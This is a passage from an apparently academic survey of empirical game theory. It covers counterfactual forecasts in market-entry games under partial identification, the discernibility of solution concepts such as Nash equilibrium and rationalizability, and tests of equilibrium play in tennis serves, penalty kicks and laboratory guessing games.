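| (0.60, 0.39) | 39.4% to 43.0% | 41.2% |
| (0.68, 0.30) | 41.8% to 44.9% | 41.8% |

If the analyst allows any equilibrium selection rule, the forecast share of markets with Firm 2 runs from 36.8% to 44.9%, so Firm 2 might be in slightly more markets than before despite the subsidy to its rival. If the firms keep dividing contested markets as they do now, the range is 40.4% to 41.8%, and Firm 2 is certain to be in fewer markets. Most of the uncertainty in this forecast therefore comes from selection, and learning the exact payoffs would remove only part of it.

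As in the airline study, the problem does not affect the forecast for empty markets, whose share falls from 25.0% to 15.4% at every point on the curve.

### Reporting every outcome the model allows

The most cautious response is to report the whole range of forecasts. *Counterfactual Analysis under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement* (2019) defines this range as every forecast obtained by combining a payoff in the identified set with a possible selection rule, and warns that it may be too wide to be useful. The limits for individual airlines in the Wright Amendment simulation were of this kind.

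Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, develop a general version. The analyst starts with an identified set from an existing method. For each payoff in the set and each draw of the hidden shocks, the analyst computes every outcome the solution concept allows under the new policy. Averaging over the shocks gives a range of probabilities for each payoff, as in the rows of the table above, and the forecast collects these ranges. To allow for sampling error, Kline and Tamer place a probability distribution on the identified set and carry it through the same steps. They prove that the forecast uses everything the data and assumptions imply. They applied the method to airlines, examining changes in profits and in the set of competing carriers, and the computation took less than an hour on an ordinary computer.

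The approach holds the payoffs and the distribution of hidden shocks at their estimated values, except where the policy changes them, and places no restrictions on equilibrium selection. It can forecast entry, profits and welfare under taxes, subsidies or new competitors.

The solution concept may change too. A regulator might ask what would happen if two competing firms began to maximise their joint profit. In the running example, cooperating firms both enter only where each monopoly profit exceeds c₁ + c₂. This sum is between 0.98 and 1.00 everywhere on the curve, so joint entry would fall from 9.5% to between 2.5% and 2.7%. This forecast hardly depends on the individual effects, which are uncertain.

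Kline and Tamer also insist on allowing firms to randomise, because a policy can create markets with no pure equilibrium even if the original data contained no such markets. Suppose three firms stand in a circle, and each wants to enter exactly when the next one stays out. If Firm 1 enters, Firm 3 stays out, so Firm 2 enters, and then Firm 1 would rather have stayed out. If Firm 1 stays out instead, a similar contradiction follows, so this market has no pure equilibrium.

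### Picking one forecast from the range

A policymaker may need a single forecast rather than a range. *Counterfactual prediction in complete information games* (Jun and Pinkse, 2020) derives sharp bounds on forecasts for games with pure Nash play and compares ways of choosing a point within them. One is to take the midpoint. Another is to put a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over shares that sum to one, on the unknown probabilities and use it to choose a forecast. A third is to choose the probabilities with maximum entropy, meaning the most evenly spread ones that the bounds allow. A fourth is to minimise the worst possible error subject to a constraint on entropy. Pinkse and Jun (2016), presenting an earlier version in Amsterdam, judged maximum entropy "the least of several evils".

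None of these methods adds information about how firms will behave, and the choice between them can change the forecast. Take the subsidy to Firm 1 again, and suppose the analyst knows that both competition effects are 0.5. Firm 2's entry rate then lies between 36.8% and 40.4%. Spreading probability evenly between the two equilibria in each contested market gives the midpoint, 38.6%. Spreading it as evenly as possible over the four market outcomes gives 40.4%. Each contested market must go to one firm or the other, and markets with Firm 2 alone are now much rarer than markets with Firm 1 alone, so the most even distribution gives Firm 2 every contested market. An analyst who wants to assume as little as possible must therefore still choose what to spread probability over.

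These point forecasts take the solution concept as given. They would not have helped the government in Kashaev and Salcedo's example, where the Nash forecast for empty markets was already a single number.

Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer suggested a similar completion for firms that know only their own profits and are assumed only to be rational. In the private-profit version of the running example, a level-2 firm thinks its rival's chance of entering is between 0.31 and 0.50. The analyst can assume where in this range firms' beliefs lie, such as halfway, or estimate it from data. A policy would change the range, but the analyst would keep beliefs at the same relative position within it. This assumes that the policy doesn't change how optimistic firms are, which is hard to justify if firms learn something about their rivals from the policy itself.

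### Carrying observed play over

If the data already contain markets that resemble the world after the policy, the analyst can use outcomes in those markets to forecast the policy's effect. Labour economists have long done this with decomposition methods, for example by applying the observed relationship between the minimum wage and earnings to a different minimum wage. Canen and Song (2020), in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*, ask when the same approach works for games.

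Suppose Firm 1 has a depot that raises its profit by 0.5 in some of the markets in the running example, and the government will pay it 0.5 to enter the others. Firm 2 enters 40.4% of the markets with a depot, so the forecast is that it will enter 40.4% of the subsidised markets. The analyst can make this forecast without estimating c₁ or c₂ or assuming how firms choose between equilibria, because the 40.4% already reflects what they do in contested markets.

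Canen and Song prove that this forecast equals the one from the full model under three main conditions. The policy must change only something that every firm can observe, and it must keep markets within the range seen in the data. Where the policy doesn't change which equilibrium outcomes are possible at given payoffs, firms must also select each outcome as often as before. This third condition is unnecessary if there is only one equilibrium. The proof covers Nash and correlated equilibrium, with complete or private information. The simple calculation also requires that the observed variable be unrelated to hidden profits. For example, if Firm 1 had put its depots where it had other advantages, a forecast based on the depot markets would overstate its response to a subsidy.

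If the policy moves some markets out of range, the analyst can still report bounds by allowing any outcome in those markets. If it moves a tenth of markets out of range, the bounds on the entry forecast are ten percentage points wide. Canen and Song show that these bounds cannot be narrowed without further assumptions.

The third condition is the one a policy can easily break. Kashaev and Salcedo note that when only one firm receives a subsidy, the firms may come to regard that firm as the natural entrant. If Firm 1 then took every contested market, Firm 2's entry rate would be 36.8%, and the estimate from the depot markets would be 3.7 points too high, which is the entire share of contested markets. Canen and Song simulated such a switch, from equal chances for the two firms to Firm 1 always entering. The true outcome could then fall outside their bounds, though only slightly when the policy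 change was small. They consider the condition reasonable for small changes, such as the 10% increases in market size that applied papers often study.

They also tested the method on the full repeal of the Wright Amendment in 2014. Their forecasts of entry, based on data from before the repeal, did well for Southwest and United. This is better evidence than a simulation, because the outcome was not available to the model, but it concerns one law and one airport.

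The method does not cover mergers, other changes in the set of players, or policies that remove an option, because the data contain no play under the new arrangement. It also does not cover policies that change something only one firm can see, because these would alter what the other firms expect.

Kashaev and Salcedo's subsidy goes to firm 1 only if it is alone in the market, so it changes how much a rival's entry reduces firm 1's profit. Ordinary differences in convenience between markets don't have this effect, so the method can't use them to forecast what the subsidy would do. If the government had already tried the subsidy in some randomly chosen markets, the analyst would see that 15.8% of them were empty and would not need to know why. Without such a trial, the method's bounds on that share run from 0 to 100%.

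### Bounding the forecast directly

*Counterfactual Identification and Latent Space Enumeration in Discrete Outcome Models*, by Gu, Russell and Stringham, bounds the forecast without assuming a distribution for hidden profits. A model with finitely many outcomes divides the possible values of those profits into finitely many regions. Values in the same region imply the same possible outcomes under each policy, so only the region's total probability matters. When the observed characteristics also take finitely many values, the analyst can list the regions and treat their probabilities as unknowns. A linear program then finds the largest and smallest forecasts consistent with the data. The analyst can add further assumptions as constraints and see how much each one narrows the range. The paper applies the method to mobile phone choices and airline entry.

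The forecast holds fixed the distribution of hidden profits, whatever it may be, along with the payoffs and the rule that says which outcomes are possible. In the running example, the subsidy fills an empty market if Firm 1 was within 0.5 of breaking even there. In the data, 25.0% of markets are empty, but without an assumed distribution we can't tell how close Firm 1 was to entering them. The forecast is therefore that anywhere from 0 to 25.0% of markets stay empty, compared with exactly 15.4% under the normal distribution. Markets with depots would narrow this range again, since they show how Firm 1 responds to an extra 0.5.

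Kline and Tamer point out that this method and those of Jun and Pinkse and of Canen and Song were designed for averages of behaviour, such as entry rates, and for particular kinds of policy. Canen and Song's later version also covers some measures of profit and welfare. Gu and colleagues' framework also leaves out randomised strategies, but it doesn't require estimating the payoffs first, so the analyst doesn't have to describe a complicated identified set when the policy question concerns a single number.

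## Can the data show which solution concept produced them?

A non-empty identified set shows only that the assumed solution concept could have generated the data. In Kashaev and Salcedo's subsidy example, the analyst who assumed Nash play matched every observed frequency but was wrong about how the firms played. Pure Nash play with competition effects of 0.5 fits the artificial data perfectly, but so does rationalizable play with effects of 0.9, in which both firms enter most contested markets because each wrongly expects to be alone. To conclude that the firms played Nash, the analyst must also show that no other solution concept fits the data.

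### The distribution of play

Kashaev and Salcedo use a function they call the distribution of play to compare all the ways firms might behave. This function, h(y, x, e), gives the probability of outcome y in a market with observed characteristics x and hidden shocks e. In the artificial data, h gives probability 1 to "Firm 2 only" in every contested market. If the firms instead settled on each of the three equilibria equally often, then in a market where both monopoly profits are 0.25, h would give probability 5/12 to "Firm 1 only", 5/12 to "Firm 2 only", 1/12 to neither firm entering and 1/12 to both entering.

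A selection rule can be defined only once a solution concept has determined the possible outcomes, but h describes behaviour without any theory. The analyst never observes h directly, because the shocks are hidden. The choice frequencies at a given x are the average of h over the shocks.

A solution concept S maps the payoffs θ to S(θ), the set of distributions of play that the concept permits. For Nash equilibrium, S(θ) contains every distribution h that is, in each market, a weighted average of that market's equilibria.

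### The definition of discernibility

Let Ψ be the set of all pairs (θ, h) that the analyst's other assumptions allow. The concept S is discernible relative to Ψ if Ψ does not contain two pairs (θ, h) and (θ′, h′) such that

- h ∈ S(θ), so the firms in the first pair follow the concept,
- h′ ∉ S(θ′), so the firms in the second pair do not,
- E[h(x, e) | x; θ] = E[h′(x, e) | x; θ′] for almost every x, so both pairs produce the same choice frequencies.

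In the running example, Nash play with effects of 0.5 and mistaken guesses with effects of 0.9 produce the same distribution of outcomes, so Nash equilibrium is not discernible there.

Discernibility depends on Ψ as well as on S. If the analyst's assumptions left only one member in Ψ, every concept would be discernible, because there would be nothing to confuse it with. A finding that firms played Nash is therefore only as credible as the assumptions that define Ψ.

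The definition also classifies firms by what they do, whatever their reasoning. If Firm 2 always decided first and took every contested market, h would be the same as under simultaneous pure Nash play with Firm 2 favoured, and the analyst would correctly classify the behaviour as Nash. Kashaev and Salcedo write that at most one of several discernible concepts can explain the data, so a researcher who finds one that fits can ignore the rest. This is true only of concepts that don't overlap, because data from Nash play, for example, always fit rationalizability too.

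### Recovering the payoffs

Their main result uses four assumptions:

- **Large support.** Each firm has an observed variable, such as distance, that changes its own profit and can take any real value.
- **Normal shocks.** The hidden shocks are normal and may be correlated across firms.
- **Exclusion restriction.** The variables and the shocks affect play only by changing profits, so two markets with the same profits and the same other characteristics have the same distribution of play.
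- **Rationalizability.** Firms play only rationalizable actions.

The first step of the argument is to recover the payoffs by identification at infinity. In markets that Firm 2 is certain to enter, Firm 1 would enter 30.9% of the time if c₁ were 0.5 and 18.4% if it were 0.9, so Firm 1's entry rate in these markets rules out the second explanation of the artificial data.

Recovering the correlation between the firms' shocks is harder, and Kashaev and Salcedo believe they were the first to do it under a concept weaker than pure Nash equilibrium. They use markets so inconvenient for Firm 1 that only an enormous favourable shock would make it enter. If the correlation is 0.6, a shock of 10 standard deviations for Firm 1 comes with a shock of about 6 for Firm 2. Firm 2 will then almost certainly enter if it needs a shock of 4, and almost certainly stay out if it needs 8. It switches from entering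 to staying out when the shock it needs is about 6, and dividing 6 by 10 gives the correlation. Contested markets have a negligible effect on this calculation when the shocks are so large.

No real dataset contains such markets. Shocks above 4 standard deviations occur in only about one market in 32,000, and the switch is still gradual there. When Firm 1 has a shock of 4, Firm 2 enters 69% of the time if it needs a shock of at least 2, and 31% of the time if it needs at least 2.8. A researcher would have to estimate the correlation from ordinary markets and rely on the normal formula.

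### Recovering how firms play

With the payoffs known, the analyst can use the excluded variables again to recover h. A single firm with two levels of hidden profit shows how. Suppose its profit would be high in 80% of nearby towns and 30% of remote ones, and the analyst knows these shares. The firm enters 74% of nearby towns and 34% of remote ones. If it enters with probability a when profit is high and b when profit is low, then

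- 0.8a + 0.2b = 0.74 (nearby towns),
- 0.3a + 0.7b = 0.34 (remote towns).

The only solution is a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. The nearby towns alone would not determine a and b, since a = 0.925 and b = 0 also fit them. The method works because distance changes how often profit is high without changing what the firm does at a given profit.

Three profit levels would require three kinds of town, and a continuous range of profits requires a continuous range of distances. The distribution of profit must also vary enough with distance, a property called completeness. A family of distributions, one for each value z of the excluded variable, is complete if the only function that averages zero under all of them is the zero function. If two distributions of play, h and h′, gave the same frequencies at every z, their difference h − h′ would average zero at every z, so completeness implies h = h′.

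Completeness fails if distance changes only the spread of a firm's profit, which stays normally distributed around zero. A firm that enters whenever profit is positive and one that enters whenever it is negative would then both enter half the towns at every distance. The family is complete if distance instead shifts the average of a profit that follows a normal distribution or the Gumbel distribution used in logit models.

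Knowing whether the variable raises or lowers profit also matters. Kashaev shows that without this knowledge, reversing both the sign of the variable's effect and the firm's response to profit leaves the frequencies unchanged.

### Checking the concept

The analyst can then check, market by market, whether the recovered h belongs to S(θ). For pure Nash equilibrium in the entry game, the check is whether exactly one firm enters each contested market. If the payoffs are known, this check does not require completeness. In the artificial data, the uncontested markets account for all the observed cases of no entry and joint entry, so each contested market must have exactly one entrant.

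Allowing for mixed equilibria makes the check harder, because empty markets and joint entry can occur in contested markets at rates that depend on profits. The table compares two ways of playing contested markets when both competition effects are 0.5. In the mixed equilibrium, the firms randomise at the rates their payoffs imply. Under a "blind rule", they ignore their exact profits, and outcomes in every contested market occur with the mixed equilibrium's average frequencies.

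| Each firm's monopoly profit | Mixed equilibrium: nobody | Mixed equilibrium: both | Blind rule: nobody | Blind rule: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 64% | 4% | 26% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 26% | 24% |
| 0.40 | 4% | 64% | 26% | 24% |
| All contested markets | 26% | 24% | 26% | 24% |

The blind rule is rationalizable, since any outcome is rationalizable in a contested market, but it isn't Nash play. At a profit of 0.10, no mixture of equilibria has both firms entering more than 4% of the time. The overall frequencies in the last row are identical, so only data on outcomes at different profits can distinguish the blind rule from Nash play.

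### The theorem and its converse

Kashaev and Salcedo prove that, under the four assumptions, every solution concept that permits only rationalizable play is discernible, including Nash equilibrium, the most important case. Because the analyst can recover θ and h, two (θ, h) pairs that produce the same frequencies must be identical, so one can't follow the concept while the other violates it. The result holds for any number of players, for more than two actions, and for players who help one another, such as participants in a revolt that succeeds only if enough people join.

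Under the theorem's assumptions, some payoffs fit the data under the concept if and only if the firms followed it, which makes this stronger than the usual check of fit. The conclusion of the 2019 version states that the identified set is empty if and only if the concept generated the data, but the correct word is "non-empty". The abstract of the journal article, *Discerning Solution Concepts for Discrete Games* (Kashaev and Salcedo, 2021), defines discernibility as being able to determine whether a concept generated the data, which agrees with the corrected statement.

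Their negative result is that, without the exclusion restriction, Nash equilibrium is not discernible even if the analyst knows every payoff parameter, unless Nash and rationalizable play coincide. The two coincide if, for example, at most one player cares what the others do.

In the proof, the firms use the blind rule to reproduce the mixed equilibrium's average frequencies at each value of the excluded variables. (The printed formula mistakenly gives a total instead of an average, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The frequencies then match Nash play everywhere, although the firms are not playing Nash. But the blind rule has to change with the excluded variables, which the exclusion restriction forbids. In the running example, both firms would enter 24.0% of contested markets without a depot near Firm 2 and 25.0% of those with one, even where profits were identical.

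Kashaev and Salcedo suggest that the negative result applies to laboratory experiments, where payoffs are known. This seems too pessimistic, because an experimenter usually sets each player's whole payoff, including the part that is a hidden shock in field data. The experimenter can then observe the distribution of play directly.

### Cooperation and caution

Kashaev and Salcedo extend the theorem to firms that may be rationalizable, maxmin or cooperative players. If firms are maxmin or cooperative, some payoffs can't be recovered from any data, but h still can. The simplest way to distinguish the three types is to compare how often a firm enters when its rival is certain to stay out with how often it enters when its rival is certain to enter, and convert the difference into units of profit. If the competition effects are 0.6 and 0.4, the differences are 0.6 and 0.4 for rationalizable firms,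 1.0 (the sum of the effects) for both cooperative firms, and 0 for both maxmin firms. This comparison doesn't require normal shocks, but it works only if the two effects differ.

The 2019 version claims that, with normal shocks, every concept within the three families is discernible whatever the size of the effects. Two examples show that this claim is too strong.

- **Cautious firms or no competition.** Maxmin firms, as the section on cooperation and caution showed, can enter exactly as often as less profitable firms that don't compete. The less profitable firms play Nash and the maxmin firms don't.
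- **A cartel or competitors.** Suppose two competitors have effects of 0.5 each, play pure Nash equilibrium, and leave each contested market to the more profitable firm. Both enter when each monopoly profit exceeds 0.5, and otherwise the more profitable firm enters alone if it can make money. Cooperating firms with effects of 0.25 each do exactly the same, because they both enter only when each profit exceeds the sum of the effects.

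In each example, the two distributions of play are identical at every value of profit, so neither more data nor better variables would distinguish the solution concepts. The proof fails because it reuses the argument for rationalizable play, which relies on the analyst knowing the payoffs. Which solution concept is correct matters for policy, because breaking up the cartel in the second example would raise joint entry from 9.5% to 16.1% of markets, whereas nothing would change if the firms were already competing.

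An earlier paper by Kashaev includes the missing condition, that the two competition effects must differ in size. The second problem would not arise in the artificial data either, even though both effects are 0.5. In those data, Firm 2 takes contested markets in which Firm 1 would be more profitable, which a cartel would not allow.

### How much the assumptions demand

Kashaev and Salcedo propose the logarithm of an airline's distance from a market as a variable with large support, meaning unlimited range. The logarithm falls without limit as distance approaches zero, but profit would then have to grow without limit too. An airline based one metre from an airport doesn't earn vastly more there than one based a kilometre away. Kashaev makes the same objection to using the logarithm of a price.

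The problem gets worse with more firms, because the proof isolates each pair using markets where every other firm's choice is certain. Suppose again that convenience varies as much as monopoly profit. In about one market in 100, a given firm has a 99% chance of staying out. With six airlines, the four outside the pair would all have that chance in about one market in 100 million, if their conveniences were independent.

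With normally distributed shocks, bounded variables can serve the same purpose, but for games Kashaev's argument requires the analyst to already know how strongly each variable affects profit and how the shocks are correlated. Learning the strength of the effect in a game requires a variable that is unbounded in one direction, such as income, which can be very large but not negative.

The exclusion restriction requires firms to choose between equilibria in the same way in markets that differ only in the excluded variable. Nash equilibrium doesn't require this, so firms can easily play Nash and still violate the restriction. Suppose the firms treat Firm 2 as the natural entrant near its depot and Firm 1 as the natural entrant everywhere else. They play pure Nash equilibrium in every market, but no single distribution of play fits both kinds of market. An analyst who imposed the restriction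 would find no payoffs that fit and would wrongly conclude that the firms didn't play Nash.

Completeness guarantees a unique answer with unlimited data, but small errors can change that answer drastically. Suppose a firm's entry probability swings from 1 to 0 and back to 1 each time its profit rises by one standard deviation. Averaging over a normal shock almost erases the pattern, leaving the firm's entry rate within about one part in a billion of 50% at any distance. If the cycle takes two standard deviations instead, the entry rate varies between 49.6% and 50.4%. Real firms don't behave like this, and assuming rationalizability helps because it leaves h unknown only in contested markets. But in the running example, the contested region is only half a standard deviation wide, and the analyst has to detect differences within it to check for mixed equilibria.

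Telling the mixed equilibrium from a blind rule can take a very large sample. Suppose the blind rule satisfies the exclusion restriction, with both firms entering in 24.0% of contested markets everywhere, and the analyst knows all the payoffs. Joint entry near Firm 2's depots would be 16.34% under the mixed equilibrium and 16.31% under the blind rule. The analyst would need about 4 million markets near depots for that difference to equal two standard errors. If the competition effects were 2 instead of 0.5, many more markets would be contested, the rates would be 4.8% and 4.0%, and about 3,500 markets would be enough. Detecting Nash play is therefore realistic only where competition is severe, unless the analyst assumes that firms never mix.

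### Estimators, tests and applications

The 2019 version contains no estimator and no data. Kashaev had already proposed a test of Nash play at a seminar in Toulouse. The test, described in *Testing for Nash behavior in entry games with complete information* (2016), assumes level-2 rationality and compares how well the model fits the data with and without the Nash restriction. It leaves equilibrium selection free and doesn't need the payoffs to be point identified. EconPapers listed only two citations of the 2021 article in March 2025, so few researchers seem to have taken up the approach.

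Kashaev built an estimator on the idea of treating a hidden normal variable as if it were observed. It appears in the 2022 revision of his paper on bounded variables, now called *Identification and estimation of multinomial choice models with latent special covariates* (Kashaev, 2018), which no longer includes games. The paper studies an individual consumer whose sensitivity to a product characteristic, such as price, varies with an observed trait, such as income, and with a normal taste shock. The estimator makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of the consumer's other hidden tastes, and in large samples its error shrinks at the usual rate, halving when the sample size quadruples.

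The simulations show how large those samples must be. The parameter's true value was 1. With 1,000 observations, the average error was between 1.08 and 1.51, depending on the distribution of the other tastes. With 10,000 observations, it was 0.17 when those tastes were normal but still 1.17 when their distribution had three widely separated peaks. The errors are large partly because the estimator uses the third derivative of an estimated choice probability, which amplifies small errors. Estimation would be harder still in a game, which has several hidden profits instead of one taste shock.

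Kashaev also applied the estimator to 242 households in Springfield, Missouri, choosing among five brands of margarine. A standard logit-type model put the main price coefficient at −6,332, while the new estimator put it at −39, with a standard error of 44. He concludes that the logit assumptions probably fail. The size of the gap supports this conclusion, but the new estimate is not statistically different from zero, and the sample is far smaller than the ones that gave poor results in his own simulations.

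Other researchers have tested particular kinds of behaviour with weaker assumptions. Xie (2023), in *Testing Collusion and Cooperation in Binary Choice Games*, derives testable implications of cooperative play and illustrates the test with the entry game between Walmart and Kmart. *A nonparametric test for cooperation in discrete games* uses equalities that must hold if players cooperate. It needs no formula for payoffs and no excluded variables, and it allows players to cooperate only some of the time. A rejection from either test is evidence against cooperation, but passing shows only that cooperation could have produced the data.

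*Nonparametric tests for strategic interaction effects with rationalizability* (Aradillas-López, 2019) tests whether players affect each other, and in which direction, assuming only rationalizable play in two-player games. The test can't distinguish cautious (maxmin) firms from firms that don't compete, because maxmin firms violate the rationalizability assumption.

Aguirregabiria and Xie tested whether players' beliefs are correct in games where players don't know each other's payoffs. Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs, a requirement that rationalizability drops. They found that a player predicted the opponent correctly in a matching pennies game. In a public good game, they could reject the hypothesis that beliefs were correct when the payoff from not cooperating was relatively low.

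### What a known distribution of play can forecast

An analyst who knew θ and h could forecast the effect of some policies without a solution concept. If a fuel tax lowered Firm 1's profit by 0.2 in every market, the analyst would find the firms' new profits in each market and look up what firms with those profits already do. In the artificial data, Firm 1's entry rate would fall from 40.4% to 33.1%. Pure Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs gives only a range, from 33.1% to 36.6%, because it doesn't specify which firm takes the contested markets.

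Like Canen and Song's forecast, this one carries observed play over to a new policy, so it has the same limits. If a subsidy marked one firm as the natural entrant, the old distribution of play would give wrong forecasts, while the range predicted by Nash equilibrium would still be right.

A solution concept also applies to games that the data don't contain. Suppose a third firm could enter the markets in the running example, with monopoly profits drawn from the same distribution as the other two firms' and independent of them. Under pure Nash play, a market stays empty only if all three monopoly profits are negative, so the share of empty markets would fall from 25% to 12.5%. The distribution of play for two firms gives no forecast, because it contains no information about how either firm responds to two rivals.

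Kashaev and Salcedo add that evidence for a general theory in one setting supports using it in another. Researchers often cite studies of tennis serves and football penalties in support of Nash equilibrium elsewhere. Those studies cover only zero-sum games, and Kashaev and Salcedo are unsure whether the studies' methods extend to games like market entry, where both firms can lose.

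## What does play show when the payoffs are already known?

Studies of tennis serves and football penalties reverse the usual problem of inferring preferences from play. The researchers already know that these players want to win the point, or to score or save the penalty, and test whether the players act as a solution concept predicts. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoff for every combination of actions.

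### Serves and penalty kicks

A tennis server can aim to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver can lean either way. The table gives the server's chance of winning the point in an example from *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023).

| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve to the left** | 58% | 79% |
| **Serve to the right** | 73% | 49% |

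An opponent can exploit a predictable player, so the only equilibrium is mixed. The receiver leans left two-thirds of the time, which gives the server a 65% chance of winning the point whether the serve goes left or right. If the receiver leaned left only half the time, the server would win 68.5% of serves to the left and 61% of serves to the right.

In real matches, nobody observes the four probabilities or which way the receiver leans. But if receivers play their part of the equilibrium, servers must win equally often in both directions. Equilibrium also implies that the direction of one serve doesn't help predict the next.

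Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax play at Wimbledon*, tested both predictions on about 3,000 serves from ten men's championship matches. They split each match into four contests, one for each server on each side of the court. They could not reject equal win rates, but they found that servers changed direction too often for their choices to be random.

Penalty kicks are harder to study because a kicker rarely meets the same goalkeeper twice, and each pair has its own equilibrium. In *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous*, Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) therefore worked out which predictions still hold when averaged over different pairs. One is that kickers choose the centre more often than goalkeepers do, which was true in 459 kicks from the top French and Italian leagues. They also tested whether individual kickers were equally likely to score in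 every direction. Of the 27 kickers with at least five kicks, 5 failed the test at the 10% level, compared with the 2.7 expected by chance. Five or more failures would happen about one time in eight even if every kicker played the equilibrium, so this is weak evidence against it.

Samples this small can hide sizeable mistakes. Suppose the receivers in 40 contests like the one in the table leaned left 60% of the time instead of 67%. Servers would then win 66.4% of points to the left and 63.4% to the right. In simulations by Gauriot and colleagues, the better of the two older tests rejected equilibrium in only 8.5% of such samples, compared with about 5% when play is in equilibrium.

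Their own data came from the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system and covered 465,262 serves in 3,172 matches. With 7,000 simulated contests, their new test detected a difference of 0.75 percentage points in 85% of samples. Men's first serves still passed the test easily. From one side of the court, for example, men won 65.0% of points when they served left and 64.7% when they served right.

The corresponding figures for women were 57.9% and 56.6%. The new test includes a random draw, so Gauriot and colleagues ran it 10,000 times on the same data. It rejected equal win rates on women's first serves in 45% of runs, compared with 0.01% for men. The difference among women came from serves to lower-ranked receivers; servers facing the better half of the women did equally well in both directions. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that predictable receivers lose so often against the faster men's serve that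 few of them reach the top matches. Even for women, the average difference between directions was only about one point in a hundred.

Both sexes still changed direction too often. After a serve to the right, a man who served equally often each way overall would serve right again 42% of the time, and a woman 34%. Higher-ranked men did this less, but rank made no difference among women.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, instead rejected equal win rates for most of the elite players they studied, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. They counted serves aimed at the receiver's body as a third direction and let the chance of winning a point depend on the score and on the directions of the last two first serves. Both studies can be right, because a server's win rates may be equal on average but unequal after particular sequences of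 serves.

Anderson and colleagues calculated that Nadal would win 91.5% of his service games against Djokovic, up from 71%, if he chose the best direction for every serve and Djokovic didn't adapt. If all points were alike, that would require winning about 71% of his service points instead of 59%, which seems a very large gain from direction alone. They concluded that estimation error could not explain such gains, but they don't recommend the strategy because a receiver would eventually learn to predict it.

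Anderson and colleagues attribute the lost points mainly to wrong beliefs. Servers choose sensibly given what they seem to believe about their own and their opponents' strengths, but those beliefs are inaccurate, and Nash equilibrium requires accurate beliefs. Muscle memory could also make repeating a serve direction more or less effective, so Anderson and colleagues argue that a pattern in the serves is not evidence against equilibrium on its own.

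Evidence from other sports is also mixed. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, rejected equilibrium play in professional baseball and American football. Sentana (2025), in *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, had junior footballers take penalties repeatedly against the same opponents, which avoids averaging over different pairs of players. The results were consistent with equilibrium.

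### Why a tennis court is a poor model of a market

Tennis data can't distinguish Nash play from caution. In the example above, leaning left two-thirds of the time is the receiver's equilibrium strategy, and it also maximises his worst-case payoff. Nash and cautious strategies coincide in every two-player zero-sum game if players can randomise. They differ in a contested market, where cautious firms all stay out.

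The serving game also has only one equilibrium, so tennis players, unlike firms in a contested market, never have to settle on one of several. Predictability hurts a receiver, who loses points by always leaning left, but it helps a firm, which gets a contested market to itself if everyone expects it to enter. The pressure that Gauriot and colleagues think drives weak receivers out of men's tennis therefore has no direct equivalent in market entry.

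Skill at equilibrium play may not transfer between games. One study found that professional footballers played the equilibrium in abstract laboratory games, but a later study failed to replicate this, and Wooders argued that the original data did not support the finding. Expert chess players played one laboratory game much as students do, even though they might be expected to reason well about an opponent's next moves.

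### Guessing games

Laboratory games can be designed so that different ways of reasoning lead to different choices. In a 2006 experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford, 88 subjects each played 16 two-player guessing games. A player earned more the closer their guess was to a target fraction or multiple of the other player's guess. Subjects faced a new opponent in each game and saw no results until the end, so they had almost no chance to learn from experience.

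In one of the games, a player guesses between 100 and 900 and aims for half of the opponent's guess. The opponent guesses between 100 and 500 and aims for 0.7 times the player's guess. Several rules lead to different guesses:

- **One step.** The player expects the opponent to guess at random, which averages 300, and guesses 150.
- **Two steps.** The player expects a one-step opponent, who would guess 350, and guesses 175.
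- **Nash equilibrium.** Both players guess 100, the lowest number allowed.
- **One round of removal.** The opponent can't guess above 500, so no guess above 250 is a best response to any belief. This is level-1 rationality, which allows anything from 100 to 250.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford assigned a subject to a rule if the subject made exactly the guess it predicts in at least 7 of the 16 games. By this test, 20 subjects (22.7%) were one-step players, 12 (13.6%) were two-step players and 8 (9.1%) were Nash players. About half the subjects did not meet the threshold for any rule.

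Kline (2018), in *An empirical model of non-equilibrium behavior in games*, analysed the same guesses with a model in which one person can use different rules in different games. The model also allows for subjects who complete one round of removal and then guess anywhere in the remaining range, and for subjects who guess anywhere. The best-fitting model had five types of subject. Each row of the table except the last shows how often one type uses each rule. The last row averages across the types, weighted by their estimated shares of the population.

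| Share of subjects | Any guess | One round of removal | One step | Two steps | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 49% | 31% | 10% | 4% | 7% |
| 20% | 15% | 11% | 70% | 0% | 4% |
| 15% | 11% | 24% | 19% | 42% | 4% |
| 15% | 4% | 40% | 6% | 4% | 45% |
| 6% | 0% | 2% | 8% | 90% | 0% |
| **All guesses** | 27% | 26% | 23% | 14% | 11% |

Nash equilibrium accounts for about one guess in nine. The type that uses it most does so less than half the time, so the 8 "Nash players" in the earlier count were probably people who often, but not always, found the equilibrium. Kline's estimates imply that about 9.5% of subjects would pass the 7-game test for Nash, close to the observed 9.1%. The two analyses therefore give similar counts but lead to different interpretations of them.

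The first column is also a problem for analysts who assume only that players are rational. In the game above, a random guess between 100 and 900 is above 250 about 81% of the time. The estimates therefore imply that about 22% of all guesses in that game are not a best response to any belief. This figure depends partly on the model, which must treat guesses that fit no other rule as random.

### When the shares are identified

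In a single game, a population where half the people always use Nash and half always use one step of reasoning produces the same distribution of guesses as a population where everyone tosses a coin to choose between the two rules. The analyst can distinguish the two populations only by watching the same people play several games.

Two games may not be enough either. Kline gives an example with two types of people who differ in how often they use Nash rather than one step. In one population, 16% of people use Nash 65% of the time and the others use it 40% of the time. In another, 30% use it 30% of the time and the others use it 50% of the time. The two populations produce identical results over two games. A third game separates them in principle, but 9.8% of people in the first population would use Nash in all three games, compared with 9.6% in the second.

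Kline proves that the shares are point identified if, among other conditions:

- the analyst knows the list of possible rules and the maximum number of types, R
- each subject plays at least 2R − 1 suitable games, which is 9 for five types
- the rules that predict a single guess do so far enough apart that a slip in calculation can't turn one into another
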